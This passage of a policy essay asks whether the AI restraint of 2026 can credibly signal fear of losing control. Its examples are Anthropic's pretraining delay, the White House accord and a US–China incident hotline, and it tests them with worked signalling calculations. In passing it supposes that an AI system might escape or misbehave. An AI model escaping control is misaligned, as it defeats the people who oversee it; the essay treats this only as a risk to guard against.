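In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objects that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He thinks the arguments for chip controls may be sound, but that leading with them leaves less political room for cooperation. He would start with the losses both countries fear.

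Chinese commentators who took Amodei's fear as sincere are hard to find, at least in English-language coverage. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, shared some of Amodei's unease. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post that Liu wrote on 13 September, which spread widely in China. Liu regretted that AI would soon match the skill he had spent years perfecting. He saw no point in holding back because other companies would build their models anyway, and wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

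This is the reasoning of the trust dilemma, in which someone races because he expects everyone else to. But Liu feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he especially did not want Anthropic to be one of them. A reader like Liu would think that an American proposal to slow down while cutting China off from chips and models made that outcome more likely, even if its author was sincere.

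### Six weeks in November

On 30 November Amodei announced modest restraints on Anthropic's own AI development. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones.

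Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation that would go further, with speed limits and rules on risk assessment and auditing. He recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, while Anthropic had adopted 14 days on its own. One would expect this gap from a frightened company that can't trust its competitors, but also from one that merely wanted everyone to slow down equally so that it could keep its lead.

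At the worked example's rate, an unafraid state would lose 2.6 by waiting six weeks (about 1.4 months), so it would accept the delay for a deception worth 10. Companies are not states, but a competitor should likewise not treat a delay this short as strong evidence of fear. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January, and an extension would be stronger evidence.

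*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so nobody outside can confirm that the company moved it. The best available check is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, which said that the company had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the author believes that Anthropic did move something. But the prospectus said the delay was to protect the model from theft, which a company with no fear of losing control would also want.

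The market's reaction also makes it harder to read the announcement as a sign of fear, because if investors reward a company for announcing a delay, an unafraid company has a reason to announce one too. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose by about 10 percent on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from Amodei's essay.

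UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. A company that was not afraid would gain more by keeping those engineers in their old jobs, so this change would be harder to fake profitably. But smaller research projects continued during the delay, which should help Anthropic make up part of the lost time.

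Many American readers suspected a commercial motive from the start. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Chinese commentators read the same proposal as motivated by national rivalry. Both groups mostly agree that fear was not the whole explanation.

### The accord and the hotline

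Governments acted in the autumn of 2026 but gave up little by doing so. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei thinks it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord does not require anyone to train a smaller model or wait longer before training a larger one, so a government that wanted to race could sign it without hesitation.

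Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington had announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. In his second essay, Amodei praised the reporting channel but asked Washington not to relax export controls.

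Agreeing to talk is compatible with almost any belief about AI. A hotline is useful to any government that worries about the other side's accidents, so American officials who trusted their own companies might still want a call from Beijing if a Chinese system escaped. The dialogue could reveal more about what each side believes if they use it to share evidence of misbehaving models or to discuss limits that would be painful to accept.

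### Many motives for one act

Yoder's third barrier to reassurance is that a state watching a cooperative act often can't tell which motive produced it. This differs from deliberate mimicry, because a government may sincerely slow its AI programme for reasons unrelated to losing control.

A larger sacrifice doesn't always solve this problem. In the worked example, an unafraid state loses 1.9 for each month of slowing and gives up after 5.3 months. If slowing also wins the government votes from people worried about their jobs, and those votes are worth 1 a month to it, it loses only 0.9 a month and can keep going for 11.1 months. That leaves a range of only 0.9 months before the 12-month deadline. If the votes are worth 2 a month, it will slow down even if nobody believes it is afraid.

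Each of the American acts and proposals of 2026 has several plausible explanations. The table lists possible motives that a suspicious rival would have to consider, and more than one could apply at once.

| Act or proposal | How fear of losing control would explain it | What else would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | They may catch dangers that staff miss | Reassuring investors and regulators |
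| Anthropic delays pretraining | Safety work needs time | Protecting its models from theft; good publicity after a share sale |
| Companies ask for industry-wide limits | Nobody can safely stop alone | Leaders want to hold their competitors in place |
| Tighter chip controls | A careless rival could cause a catastrophe | Keeping the American lead |
| The White House accord | Labs need better internal controls | Calming voters; avoiding binding laws |
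| The US–China hotline | Either side could lose control | Fear of the other side's accidents only; a successful summit |
| Officials refuse to slow down | They are afraid but expect China to race | They are not afraid |

Combining a slowdown with other measures can make the motive behind it even harder to read. Suppose Beijing sees a 20 percent chance that Washington is driven mainly by fear, a 50 percent chance that it mainly wants to protect its lead, and a 30 percent chance that it is mainly playing to voters or business. Suppose also that 80 percent of fearful governments, 70 percent of those protecting a lead, and 40 percent of those playing to voters or business would combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls. If Washington did so, Beijing should raise its estimate that fear is the main motive from 20 percent to only 25 percent.

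If the slowdown came with looser chip controls instead, the rates might be 30, 2 and 10 percent. The estimate would then rise to 60 percent, because hardly any government that cared mainly about its lead would do this. These rates are invented, but the difference between the two packages doesn't depend on their exact values. At a rate of 30 percent, though, most frightened governments would refuse the more convincing package because it would leave them too exposed.

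### Senders and receivers see different signals

Even an act with only one plausible motive might fail to persuade. In three experiments reported in Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), people who played the sender paid costs much as signalling theory predicts, but the people who received the signals did not respond as the senders expected.

If governments behave the same way, a state could give up part of its lead and believe it had made its fear obvious when its rival had learned little. It might then take the rival's continued racing as proof of bad intentions. The experiments did not involve officials who study a rival for years, so the gap in understanding between governments might be smaller. But officials also bring old suspicions, which could make it larger.

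Outsiders have to guess how much Anthropic sacrificed by holding back its Mythos model, and why it did so. Amodei has said the company probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches treats this as a defensive post written months after the fact. Mowshowitz takes a middle view, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice.

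### Ruling out the other motives

A government that wanted its restraint to be read only as fear would have to make every other explanation implausible. It would need a legal limit on all its domestic developers, since a rival can attribute one company's delay to marketing. The limit would also have to cover training and the internal use of powerful models, because a rule covering only public release would also suit a leader that wants to hide its best work.

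The government would need to publish its starting point before slowing down. Anthropic's delay was hard to verify because nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. A state could first let outside auditors record its companies' planned training runs and computing budgets, so that a rival could later compare the plan with what happened. The auditors would have to include some the rival trusted and would have to protect technical secrets.

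A slowdown announced just before an election or a summit is easy to attribute to politics. That explanation is less plausible if the government keeps the policy after investors or voters turn against it, because the rival can then rule out the idea that the government is seeking their approval.

Chip controls are the hardest part, because tightening them alongside the slowdown suggests a wish to stay ahead, while dropping them would give the rival the means to catch up. A government could leave existing controls as they are and offer to ease a specific one once the rival had accepted a comparable limit. That would be less convincing than easing the control at once, but it would be feasible for many more of the governments that are frightened.

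Finally, Washington could ask Beijing in advance what it would find convincing, which might narrow the gap that Quek found. American and Chinese officials in the new dialogue could discuss this without committing either side to anything. Beijing would have an incentive to name whatever would help China most, so Washington would have to consider whether an American government with no fear of AI would refuse each suggestion.
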